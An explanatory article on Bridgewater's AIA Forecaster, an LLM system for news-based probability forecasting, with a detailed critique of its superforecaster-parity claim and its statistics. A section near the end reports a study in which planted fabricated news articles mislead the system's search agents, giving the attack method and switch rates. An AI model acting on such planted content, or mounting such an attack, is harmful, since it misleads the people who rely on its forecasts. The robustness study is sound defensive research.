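# Bridgewater AIA Labs and its claim of superforecaster-level AI forecasting

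## What is Bridgewater AIA Labs, and what did it claim?

Bridgewater AIA Labs is the artificial intelligence unit of Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund firm in Westport, Connecticut, that manages about $102 billion. In November 2025 the unit published a technical report on the AIA Forecaster, a system that uses large language models (LLMs) to search the news and estimate the probability of future events. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AIA Forecaster* that, on the public benchmark ForecastBench, the system performed as well as human superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. They added that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was "the first work that verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale."

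Bridgewater describes the system's performance as "equal" to that of superforecasters in the report's abstract, and its results as "statistically indistinguishable" from theirs in the introduction. The second claim is weaker, because a comparison with too few questions can miss a real difference. Bridgewater also acknowledges in the abstract that the system did worse than prediction-market prices. On the unit's web page, *AIA Labs*, the company now summarizes the report as showing that the system matched superforecasters "at the time of launch", but higher on the same page it still calls the system the first publicly documented AI system to match expert forecasters at scale. Both can be true, because the system would still be the first even if others have since passed it.

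### From expert systems to an "artificial investor"

AIA Labs exists to make money in markets, and the forecasting system is one part of its research. For decades Bridgewater has relied on what it calls an expert system, in which people work out what moves prices and write rules that computers apply. Greg Jensen, one of the firm's three co-chief investment officers, wanted computers to find the rules too. Bridgewater dates that goal to 2012 and quotes Jensen on an artificial investor "that can do everything a human can". David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, worked at the firm from 2012 to 2021.

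Much of the rest of the history comes from the Bloomberg article *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024). Jensen, who joined Bridgewater in 1996, put his own money into OpenAI's first funding round and was later one of the first investors in Anthropic. In 2018 the firm hired Jasjeet Sekhon, a statistician and Yale professor, as chief scientist for the machine-learning effort. In early 2023 it formed a separate division, Artificial Investment Associate Labs, or AIA. Jensen wanted it to be separate because he thought people who also had to look after the flagship fund, Pure Alpha, would never be able to focus on it.

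Sources differ by a year on when the lab was founded. An *Institutional Investor* article that Bridgewater summarized in January 2026 gives 2022. Bloomberg gives 2023, as does Sekhon's own account, quoted in CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. Bridgewater's *Aspen Institute Selects Nina Lozinski for Its 2026 Technology Leaders Initiative* also gives 2023 as the year Jensen asked Lozinski to help launch the lab. The lab began with six people and now has more than 50.

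From late 2023, the lab tested its strategy with about $100 million of Pure Alpha's capital. On July 1, 2024, a dedicated fund began trading with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, according to Basak's unnamed sources; Bridgewater says it had raised $1.6 billion by that day. The fund was to use Bridgewater's own technology along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity.

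Jensen told Basak that language models hallucinate and do not know "what greed is, what fear is", or which causes are likely to have which effects, so people at Bridgewater would still help with risk management, acquiring data and executing trades. The trial questions Basak describes also differ from those on forecasting benchmarks. They included how asset prices would respond if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and what the Federal Reserve's quantitative tightening would do to bond prices. Answering them requires tracing a chain of cause and effect through to a price, whereas the AIA Forecaster has to give a single probability for a yes-or-no event.

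### The fund's record, and who runs the lab now

Bridgewater does not publish the AIA Macro fund's returns, so the figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Sen (2025), reporting for Reuters, put the fund's 2025 gain at 11.9% as of December 29. *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026) reports 11% for the full year. Pure Alpha, in which computers still apply rules devised by people, returned about 34%, and the S&P 500 had risen almost 17% by December 29.

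The AI fund did better in 2026, gaining 8.1% in the first half, the same as Pure Alpha (Sen, 2026, *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*). By September 29 it was up 16.4% for the year, and its annualized return since late 2023 was 13.2% (Hedgeweek, 2026, *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*, citing Reuters). The fund then managed a little over $4.5 billion.

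None of this is evidence about the AIA Forecaster. Bridgewater mentions the fund and the forecaster in the same paragraph of its web page, but neither the company nor the reporters who cover it have linked the fund's profits to the system's probabilities. The fund had been trading for sixteen months when the report came out. Its returns also depend on what it buys, how much risk it takes and how well people execute the trades, so a good or bad year doesn't show how good the probabilities were.

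Jensen still leads AIA Labs. Sekhon, listed last among the report's fourteen authors, left in March 2026 to become chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind and joined Bridgewater's board, Sen reported. Aaron Linsky, another author and the lab's founding chief technology officer, now heads engineering for the firm's wider Alpha Engine, according to Bridgewater's *Aaron Linsky*. Lozinski, also an author, is co-head of AI and machine-learning investment strategy.

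Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang, two more of the authors, kept publishing from the lab through the summer of 2026, on subjects such as mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning and training models to filter information the way investors do. The six pieces of work Bridgewater lists from that year include an automated analyst for its investors but no successor to the AIA Forecaster.

### A forecasting contest for people

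Before the report appeared, Bridgewater was already running a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, an online platform where people enter probabilities for future events. The first ran from April 15 to May 21, 2024, according to Tufts University's *Bridgewater x Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2024), and only US residents could enter. It had 50 questions in three rounds and $25,000 in prizes. A forecaster with the username Mvem won both the open and the undergraduate competition, according to Metaculus' *Bridgewater Forecasting Contest 2024* (2024).

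The second contest ran from February 3 to March 31, 2025, and again had $25,000 in prizes and 50 questions, but it was open to entrants worldwide. Metaculus split the money evenly between an open and an undergraduate ranking, and undergraduates could win in both. It also dropped the earlier guarantee of at least $50 per prize, which left more money for the top forecasters. Questions whose outcomes tend to move together, such as those on several exchange rates on one date, counted together as one question, so that a forecaster could not climb the rankings on one lucky guess about the dollar.

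The third contest ran from January 12 to March 13, 2026, again with two rankings and this time with $30,000 in prizes. Its questions leaned towards Bridgewater's business, with topics such as layoffs at AI companies, US trade policy, and the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. One question was where the S&P 500 would close on March 13 if the US added fewer than 100,000 jobs over the winter. Metaculus shows about 1,400 forecasters and a central estimate of 6,968. Job growth was below 100,000, and the index closed at 6,632, about 5% below the estimate.

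The University of Florida's *How five UF business students faced 7,000 international competitors* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people from 93 countries took part. Florida came first among 90 universities, and the five students who wrote that account earned 91% of the university's points.

Bridgewater uses the contest to recruit staff. It collected résumés from entrants in 2024, and said in *Get in the Game* (2025), a flyer for the next year's contest, that several of them had interviewed and received internship offers. Metaculus told prospective entrants in 2026 that the previous contest had led to "multiple offers" for top forecasters.

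The announcements do not list AIA Labs or its system as a competitor, and a contest with student rankings, identity checks and job interviews is plainly for people. Its results are therefore not evidence of how well the AIA Forecaster performs. Metaculus runs a separate series for software, FutureEval, which drew 173 bots in the spring of 2026. Its human comparison group is the Metaculus Pros, whom the platform selects for their forecasting record and who are a different group from superforecasters.

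### What the claim measures

Alur and colleagues study only judgmental forecasting, which they contrast with statistical forecasting. They give the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. The company can compare it with similar properties and fit a model to recent prices. Suppose a news article then reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building has begun to tilt. The news would clearly lower the price, but it is hard to turn into a number that the model could use. A judgmental forecaster reads the article, weighs it against past experience and gives a probability.

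Some people are much better at forecasting than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the first superforecasters by running forecasting tournaments, and Good Judgment, the organization that succeeded the tournaments, still identifies new ones. In the research that Alur and colleagues review, a crowd's pooled forecast often beats the experts, and superforecasters consistently beat the crowd. Specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, so "expert-level" in the report's claim refers to experts at forecasting, not to economists or generals. The same research suggests that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another, so it matters what kind of questions any claim of parity with superforecasters is based on.

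The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

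Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, an honest 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident 90% scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Skill cannot reduce the q(1 − q) term, which is larger for events with chances near 50% than for near-certainties. A Brier score of 0.10 may therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

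AI forecasts can also be compared with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract trading at 62 cents implies a probability of roughly 62%, which is the market consensus. Anyone with a more accurate estimate can profit by trading until the price moves, so the consensus of a busy market is hard to beat. In a market with few traders, the price can stay wrong for a long time.

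AIA Labs based its claim on ForecastBench, a benchmark built by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters. Earlier tests for language models used a fixed list of questions with known answers. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, explains why such lists become outdated. For example, "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose training data stop in 2022, but a model trained later may already have seen the answer. ForecastBench avoids this problem by regularly adding new questions, though this works only for systems that answer before the events resolve.

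ForecastBench draws its questions from two kinds of source. Some come from data series and ask whether a number, such as a chess player's rating or an economic indicator, will be higher on a later date. Others come from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and similar platforms, after a language model has filtered out the poor ones. Only these come with a crowd's probability that a forecaster can look up and rely on. ForecastBench has also paired questions and asked for the probability that both events happen. Alur and colleagues object that chess ratings are irrelevant to policy and economics, and they built a second, harder test from actively traded prediction markets.

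## How does the AIA Forecaster turn a question into a probability?

One ForecastBench question asks whether the total return of an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on August 20, 2024 than on July 21. The AIA Forecaster starts by giving such a question to ten separate runs of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Each run searches the news, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Alur and colleagues print an excerpt from one run on the bond question. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, and o3 started with an estimate of 62%, then adjusted it to 60% after taking into account the Federal Reserve, thin summer trading and the election.

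The system averages the ten probabilities, and a supervisor agent, which is also a language model, reads the reasoning behind them. The supervisor lists the points on which the runs differ and searches for more information to settle them. It may look up a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) or check a claim from one of the runs. It then gives a revised probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. Only a high-confidence revision replaces the average. Finally, a formula called Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%. A 60% forecast on the bond question, for example, would become about 67%.

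Alur and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributes by removing or changing parts and running it on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. These were backtests, so the search tools had to filter out later news as far as possible.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Better search provider, queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Same provider, agentic search, mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
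| One run instead of ten | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor that reads the ten forecasts but cannot search | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

Only the last row includes scaling.

### Searching the news

Alur and colleagues tried two commercial search providers, which they call Search-A and Search-B, and used each in two ways. In the simpler method, the model writes three queries before it has read anything, and the results go into its prompt. In agentic search, the model chooses each new query based on what it found in earlier searches.

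Agentic search, in which the model directs its own search, lowered the Brier score by about 0.0034 with either provider. Switching from Search-B to Search-A lowered it slightly more, by about 0.0043. Alur and colleagues suspect that Search-A did better because it answers a query directly, while a typical page from Search-B contains little relevant information.

With Search-B and queries written in advance, the score was 0.1217, hardly better than with no search at all. This may help to explain why the paper that introduced ForecastBench found that search did not improve forecasts, since its search was of this simple kind. (Its best system also saw market prices, which already reflect much of the news.)

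The best version in the comparison also had access to Bridgewater's internal collection of news, and Alur and colleagues do not say whether the other versions did. Some of the gain attributed to agentic search may therefore come from that collection.

Search matters far more when the model's own knowledge is old. o3's training data ends in May 2024 at the latest, about two months before the ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues ran a live test in August 2025, and on the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the system did without search.

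### Combining ten forecasts

Runs of the same model on the same question can differ a good deal. One may miss an important article or rely on the wrong base rate, and there is some randomness in everything a language model writes. Averaging helps for a reason that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain with an identity from 1994. If the forecasts are p₁ to pₙ, their mean is m and the outcome is y, then

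(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

The left side is the Brier score of the mean forecast. The first term on the right is the average score of the individual forecasts, and the second grows as those forecasts disagree more. The mean therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. Suppose two runs give 50% and 70%, and the event happens. They score 0.25 and 0.09, an average of 0.17, while their mean of 60% scores 0.16.

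On the ForecastBench questions, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, against 0.1182 for one run picked at random. By the identity, that difference means the runs were typically six or seven percentage points from their mean. Using the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, changed the score by only 0.0002. On MarketLiquid, AIA Labs' own set of market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs, so ten is a cautious choice.

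Ten runs of one model may still share the same mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the London forecasting company Mantic, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots. The best team used four different models. Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace. It ranked only third in accuracy on its own but disagreed more with the others. However, the models in this test worked from research gathered in advance, whereas each AIA run does its own search, which should make the runs differ more. Alur and colleagues report no test of combining different models.

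Averaging also gives a run that found the decisive fact the same weight as the runs that missed it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a case in which his own forecasting system estimated whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. One of five runs worked out that the site used static map images, which are slow to change, and gave 28%. The other four missed this, and the mean was 57%, although the answer turned out to be no.

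Alur and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model turn the ten forecasts into one. Only the supervisor that could search beat the mean, with a score of 0.1125. A model that read all the forecasts and wrote a new one scored 0.1168. Its reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers, which are often wrong, though the one in Murphy's example was right. A model asked to pick the best of the ten did worse still, at 0.1191.

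The extra searches may not explain why the supervisor that could search did better, because the two supervisors also followed different rules. The searching supervisor's revision replaced the mean forecast only when its confidence was high, while the answer from the supervisor that only read the forecasts was always used. Under the same confidence rule, the second supervisor would often have kept the mean and might have done nearly as well. Alur and colleagues did not report that test.

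The supervisor's improvement over the mean is also small, at 0.0015. Alur and colleagues give two scores for a single run with no aggregation, 0.1182 in one table and 0.1199 in another, a difference of 0.0017. A single run is noisier than a mean of ten, so this does not prove that the supervisor's lead is due to chance. But they give no error margins for these component scores, which readers need to judge a difference this small.

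Murphy tried the same kind of supervisor in preliminary tests on ForecastBench questions and found that it did worse than the mean. He does not publish the numbers. His description of the method also leaves out the confidence rule, so he may have tested a weaker version.

### Moving the result away from 50%

Platt scaling replaces a probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is a constant. The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3, or about 1.73. It is easier to see what this does with odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives about 2.02, and odds of 2.02 to 1 are a probability of about 67%. In the same way 40% becomes 33%, and 97% becomes 99.8%. A forecast of exactly 50% does not change, and no forecast crosses from one side of 50% to the other. If the system has the direction wrong, scaling makes its score worse.

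The forecast closer to an event's true chance has the better expected Brier score, so scaling 60% to 67% helps if the true chance is above the halfway point, about 63.4%, and hurts if it is below.

Alur and colleagues scale the forecasts because language models give probabilities too close to 50%, probably as a result of training on human feedback. In one of their examples, o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 put its chance of surviving any given week at over 99%, but it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events such as an error on Wikipedia.

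The other example, the bond question, is less convincing. If the index rises in 61% of months, a forecast of 60% is about right and 67% is too high. Scaling the forecast from 60% to 67% would worsen the expected score by about 0.003. The index did rise, so 67% scored better, but a single outcome cannot show that 60% was too cautious.

Across all 498 questions, though, scaling lowered the score of the ten-run mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than any other step except search produced. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Scaling barely moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve if they are right.

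Alur and colleagues took the constant, √3, from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), a theoretical paper on how to combine experts' estimates. The best value on these questions would have been 2.27, but choosing the constant to fit them risks tuning the system to one benchmark. Alur and colleagues also tried fitting the scaling to an older set of questions and applying it to ForecastBench, but the score, 0.1104, was worse than with √3.

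Neyman and Roughgarden start with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should estimate the chance of heads at two-thirds, so their average is two-thirds. But someone who had seen both flips would say three-quarters. The average is too close to the starting estimate of one-half because each expert lacks the other's evidence. Moving the average further from one-half, which forecasters call extremizing, corrects for this. If both experts had seen the same flip, the average would already be right.

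This supports extremizing better than it supports the constant √3. In the theorem, √3 is the limit as the number of experts grows, and for ten experts the formula gives about 1.62. More importantly, the theorem moves the average away from the prior, the estimate someone would make before seeing any evidence, while Platt scaling moves it away from 50%, which can be the opposite direction. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5% and the ten runs average 10%. Moving away from the prior by a factor of √3 gives nearly 14%, but Platt scaling gives about 2%.

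Ten runs of o3 searching the same news probably share much of their evidence, so they are more like two experts who saw the same coin flip. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research gives two reasons to extremize: forecasters hold partly separate evidence, and they squeeze their probabilities towards the middle of the scale. For the AIA Forecaster, the second reason is stronger. In that case, √3 is just a reasonable constant that nobody tuned to the benchmark.

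An older, closely related method takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as applying Platt scaling to that geometric mean. The older method scored 0.1085, slightly worse than applying Platt scaling to the ordinary mean of the probabilities. They also preferred Platt scaling because it needs only one number, so the system can apply it after the supervisor has revised the forecast, while the older method has to start from all ten forecasts.

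How much scaling helps seems to depend on the model. Murphy found small gains with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Does the supervisor still help after scaling?

The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on the 498 questions, and Bridgewater uses this figure to compare it with superforecasters on that set. Alur and colleagues report the same score for the mean of ten runs with scaling and no supervisor. They argue that combining scaling with the supervisor gives more accurate forecasts, but they never directly compare scaled forecasts with and without the supervisor. If both figures are correct, the supervisor's small lead disappears after scaling.

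The results on MarketLiquid support the same conclusion. The full system scored 0.1258 there. In a separate comparison of models, Alur and colleagues removed only the supervisor, and the version with o3 scored 0.1242. The difference is too small to show that the supervisor does harm, but there is little evidence in either set that the finished system needs one.

### What a fabricated article does to the forecast

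Murphy lists the AIA Forecaster among private systems, so outsiders who want to test it have to rebuild it from its description. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) uses one such imitation for comparison. In November 2026, Zhang and Stadie used another in *One Fabrication Is Enough* to test what happens when someone plants a false news story. Stadie was also one of the two lead authors of Bridgewater's report.

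In Zhang and Stadie's test, the attacker knows only the question and cannot see the system or its searches. The attacker can only publish a plausible article that favours one answer, such as a report of an invented $2.5 billion fine on Disney. The researchers wrote articles like this for 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy, and added them to archives of genuine news from 2026.

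They compared the rebuilt AIA Forecaster with several other systems, including a simple one that searches once, reads five passages and makes one forecast. They mainly measured how often a forecast that had pointed against a false article switched to the article's side. When they gave the systems the article directly on stock questions, the simple systems switched in 80% of cases and the AIA rebuild in 54%. Most of the rebuild's advantage came from reading more, since each agent saw the false article among about 22 passages instead of five. Averaging the ten agents' forecasts added little protection.

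The AIA rebuild lost this advantage when the systems had to search for the article themselves, because it searched so widely that it nearly always found it.

| Questions | Simple system found the article | Simple system switched | AIA rebuild found the article | AIA rebuild switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% |
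| Economy | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% |

The equal 33% rates on stocks are misleading. Many of the stock forecasts were close to zero, and the simple system switched sides in about 20% of cases even when it had not found the article, so most of its 33% is noise. Most of the AIA rebuild's 33% comes from the article. On politics and the economy, the rebuild was clearly easier to mislead than the simple system.

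The supervisor, which checks disputed facts, noted in 29% of the attacked runs that the false story's event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But its confidence was rarely high enough to replace the average forecast. When the systems did their own searching, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those revisions moved towards the false article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule giving less weight to any event with a single source.

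Bridgewater's own system might produce different figures. The rebuild lacked Bridgewater's internal news collection and searched a fixed archive of roughly 3,000 to 4,500 short passages instead of the live web, where a planted article would have far more competition. It also used newer models in place of o3, and the results depended heavily on the model. With Grok 4.20, the rebuild switched sides in 96% of cases when it was given the article. Zhang and Stadie chose their own values for details missing from Bridgewater's description, such as the maximum number of searches. The stock questions required a percentage return, which the AIA Forecaster was not built to predict, so the prediction-market questions are the closer test. Limiting searches to a list of trusted sources might keep some false stories out, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this, and they point out that an attacker could publish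 through a paid press-release service that the list would include.

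## How accurate was it against superforecasters and prediction markets?

The finished AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues also report scores on a 602-question version of the benchmark from August 2025, on the 76 of the 498 questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on MarketLiquid, the lab's own set of market questions.

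| Forecaster | 498 questions | 602 questions | 76 market questions | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 | – |
| o3 on its own | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |
| Public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 | – |
| Market price | – | – | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |
| p-value, system against superforecasters | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 | – |

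The system led the superforecasters by 0.0034 on the 498 questions, a tenth of their lead over the public. Its improvement over plain o3 was much larger, at 0.0145, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). On the 76 market questions, the superforecasters led the system by 0.0013.

### Who the superforecasters were

The human scores come from one survey in July 2024. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters, guaranteed each $1,000 plus bonuses for accuracy, and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. The survey lasted nine days. From about halfway through, participants could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and answer more than their own 20. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the score is that of the median forecast.

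The system was compared with the combined forecast of a small group, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. In that respect, the comparison was a harder test than the phrase "superforecaster-level" suggests. The age of the survey later became a point of dispute, for example in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026).

The 602-question version reuses the same superforecaster survey, so the second result is not an independent replication of the first. It uses ForecastBench as of August 14, 2025, but its earliest questions resolve on July 28, 2024, one week after the superforecasters' forecasts were due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so Bridgewater had no newer human forecasts to use. Most of the 104 extra questions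 are probably old ones with a later deadline. Karger and colleagues had asked for forecasts on each data series at several dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and the one-year date arrived on July 21, 2025.

Karger and colleagues report a score of 0.096 for the superforecasters on the same 498 forecasts, because they average the scores for data-series questions and market questions with equal weight, while Alur and colleagues weight every forecast equally. Under Karger and colleagues' method, the system would score about 0.094 and still be ahead, by an even smaller margin, provided that its overall result includes the 0.0753 on market questions.

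### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Alur and colleagues use this phrase because all three p-values are above 0.05, the usual threshold. To get a p-value, they average the differences between the two Brier scores on each question. They then shift the differences so that they average zero, draw 10,000 random samples from them, and count how often a sample has an average gap as large as the real one. For the 498 questions this happened about 15% of the time, so two equally good forecasters could easily end up 0.0034 apart by chance.

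Two forecasters who are not equally good could also show no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in its favour. To support a claim of equality, researchers can run an equivalence test, in which they decide how large a difference would matter and check whether the data rule out a difference of that size. Alur and colleagues do not report such a test.

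The reported p-values allow a rough estimate of the true difference in accuracy between the system and the superforecasters. If the values are one-sided, like those the Forecasting Research Institute publishes, the 95% range on the 498 questions runs from the system being 0.010 better to 0.003 worse, which would rule out a large human lead. On the 76 market questions, the near-tie is weak evidence of equal skill because the range is much wider, from 0.014 better to 0.016 worse. A gap of 0.016 is more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the public on those questions.

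Even these ranges are too narrow, because the 498 questions are not all independent. 422 of them are about data series, and these include the same question repeated for up to four dates (7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead). If a chess player's rating has risen after 90 days, it will often still be higher after 180. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which Bridgewater copied, treats every question as independent and may overstate how much the data can show. The test also doesn't account for randomness in the system's answers, which would differ somewhat if the system were run again.

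### Scaling the superforecasters too

The system's lead over the superforecasters on the 498 questions depends on Platt scaling, the final step that moves forecasts away from 50%. Before that step, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 and the version with the supervisor scored 0.1125, both slightly worse than the superforecasters' uncorrected 0.1110.

Alur and colleagues agree that a fair comparison should scale both sets of forecasts. They applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' medians with a range of constants. The superforecasters scored best at 1.72, close to the system's constant of √3 (about 1.73). Even at 1.72, which Alur and colleagues chose knowing the outcomes, the superforecasters scored worse than the system. The result also suggests that the superforecasters' medians were too close to 50% on these questions, so language models are not the only forecasters that can be too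 cautious.

Scaling improved the human score, so the system's lead must be smaller than 0.0034 when both sides are scaled. Alur and colleagues give no p-value for this smaller lead. The scaled comparison is more useful for choosing between two sources of probabilities, because anyone can apply the correction to either source. The unscaled scores come closer to measuring how well each side judged the evidence, and the superforecasters did slightly better on them.

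### Against market prices

No superforecasters answered the MarketLiquid questions, so the main comparison is with the market price. Alur and colleagues took markets on politics, economics and AI that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. They left out markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. They asked each market's question as of five dates, which for the longest-running markets were 90, 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before the market ended. This produced 1,610 questions from 322 markets, and the five questions on each market have the same answer.

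The market price scored 0.1106 and the system 0.1258. The gap of 0.0152 is more than four times the gap between the system and the superforecasters on the 498 questions, and Alur and colleagues say that the system trails the market. But the p-value is 0.057, so by the standard they applied to superforecasters, the system and the market are also "statistically indistinguishable" despite the larger gap.

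Accuracy on these questions also depends heavily on the language model. In a version without the supervisor, GPT-5 scored 0.1412, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.1456 and o3 0.1242. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.1195, but it may have had an unfair advantage because its training data run to March 2025 and the earliest forecasts are dated January 1.

Other language models have also been less accurate than prediction markets. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four models the same stored search results for 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, and all four trailed the market. In the cases where a model was furthest behind, the researchers attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information it had missed as to information it had misread.

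### How a weaker forecaster can improve on the market

Alur and colleagues also combined the system's forecasts with the market price. The mix scored 0.106, better than either alone. A small invented example shows how a less accurate forecaster can help:

| | Event that happens | Event that does not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 10% | 0.085 |
| System | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
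| One-third system, two-thirds market | 70% | 23% | 0.072 |

The system is less accurate than the market overall, but on the first event it gives the correct outcome a higher probability than the market does. Compared with the market alone, the combined forecast gains more accuracy on that event than it loses on the other.

In general, if the system has weight w and the market has weight 1 − w, then

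mixed score = w × system's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. This is the identity that explained why averaging ten runs helps, now with unequal weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a proof for any number of forecasters.

On MarketLiquid, combining the forecasts gave the lowest Brier score when the system had a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67. The weighted average of their separate scores is 0.33 × 0.1258 + 0.67 × 0.1106, or about 0.1156. The combined forecast scored 0.106, which is about 0.0096 lower. Dividing that gap by 0.33 × 0.67 gives the mean squared difference between the system's and the market's forecasts, about 0.043. Its square root is about 0.21, so the two typically differed by about 21 percentage points.

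By the same identity, the system's best weight is ½ − (gap between the two scores)/(2D), or about a third here, which matches the fitted weight. The system helps only if the gap is smaller than D; otherwise its best weight is zero. For the same reason, Grok 4 was valuable to the best team of models that Aitchison and colleagues found.

The mix of system and market forecasts beat the market by only about 0.0046, and Alur and colleagues give no significance test. They scored each question using a weight fitted without it. The fit still included the four other questions about the same market, but this can't have improved the result much because there was only one weight to fit. Their 95% range for the system's weight is 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero and so supports their view that the system's forecasts contain information that the market's do not. But they do not say whether the range accounts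 for the five questions on each market sharing one answer, and if it doesn't, it is too narrow.

Even a real gain in Brier score would not guarantee a trading profit. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the market price as a probability and ignore transaction costs and margin requirements.

### When the system sees the price

On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the system scored better than the market price. Part of the reason is that it had the price to work from. Alur and colleagues tested the system with and without the price, and with and without search:

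| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, with no language model | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

A model that had the market price in its prompt but could not search made less accurate forecasts than the price itself.

The headline score of 0.0753 matches that of the version with both search and the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, reports that the superforecasters had the price too. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right". The comparison was even in this respect, but it tested how well each side could improve on a crowd's estimate. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, which is 0.011 worse than the superforecasters scored with it, and it is not known how they would have scored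 without it.

Alur and colleagues repeated the mixing exercise on these questions, with system forecasts that already took the market price into account. Access to the price had improved the system's score from 0.085 to 0.075. The best mix gave the system about 87% of the weight and scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. They concluded that the market price adds no information to the system's forecasts, but the exercise shows only that adding the price a second time does not help. A fairer test would mix the price with the forecasts made without it, and they do not report one.

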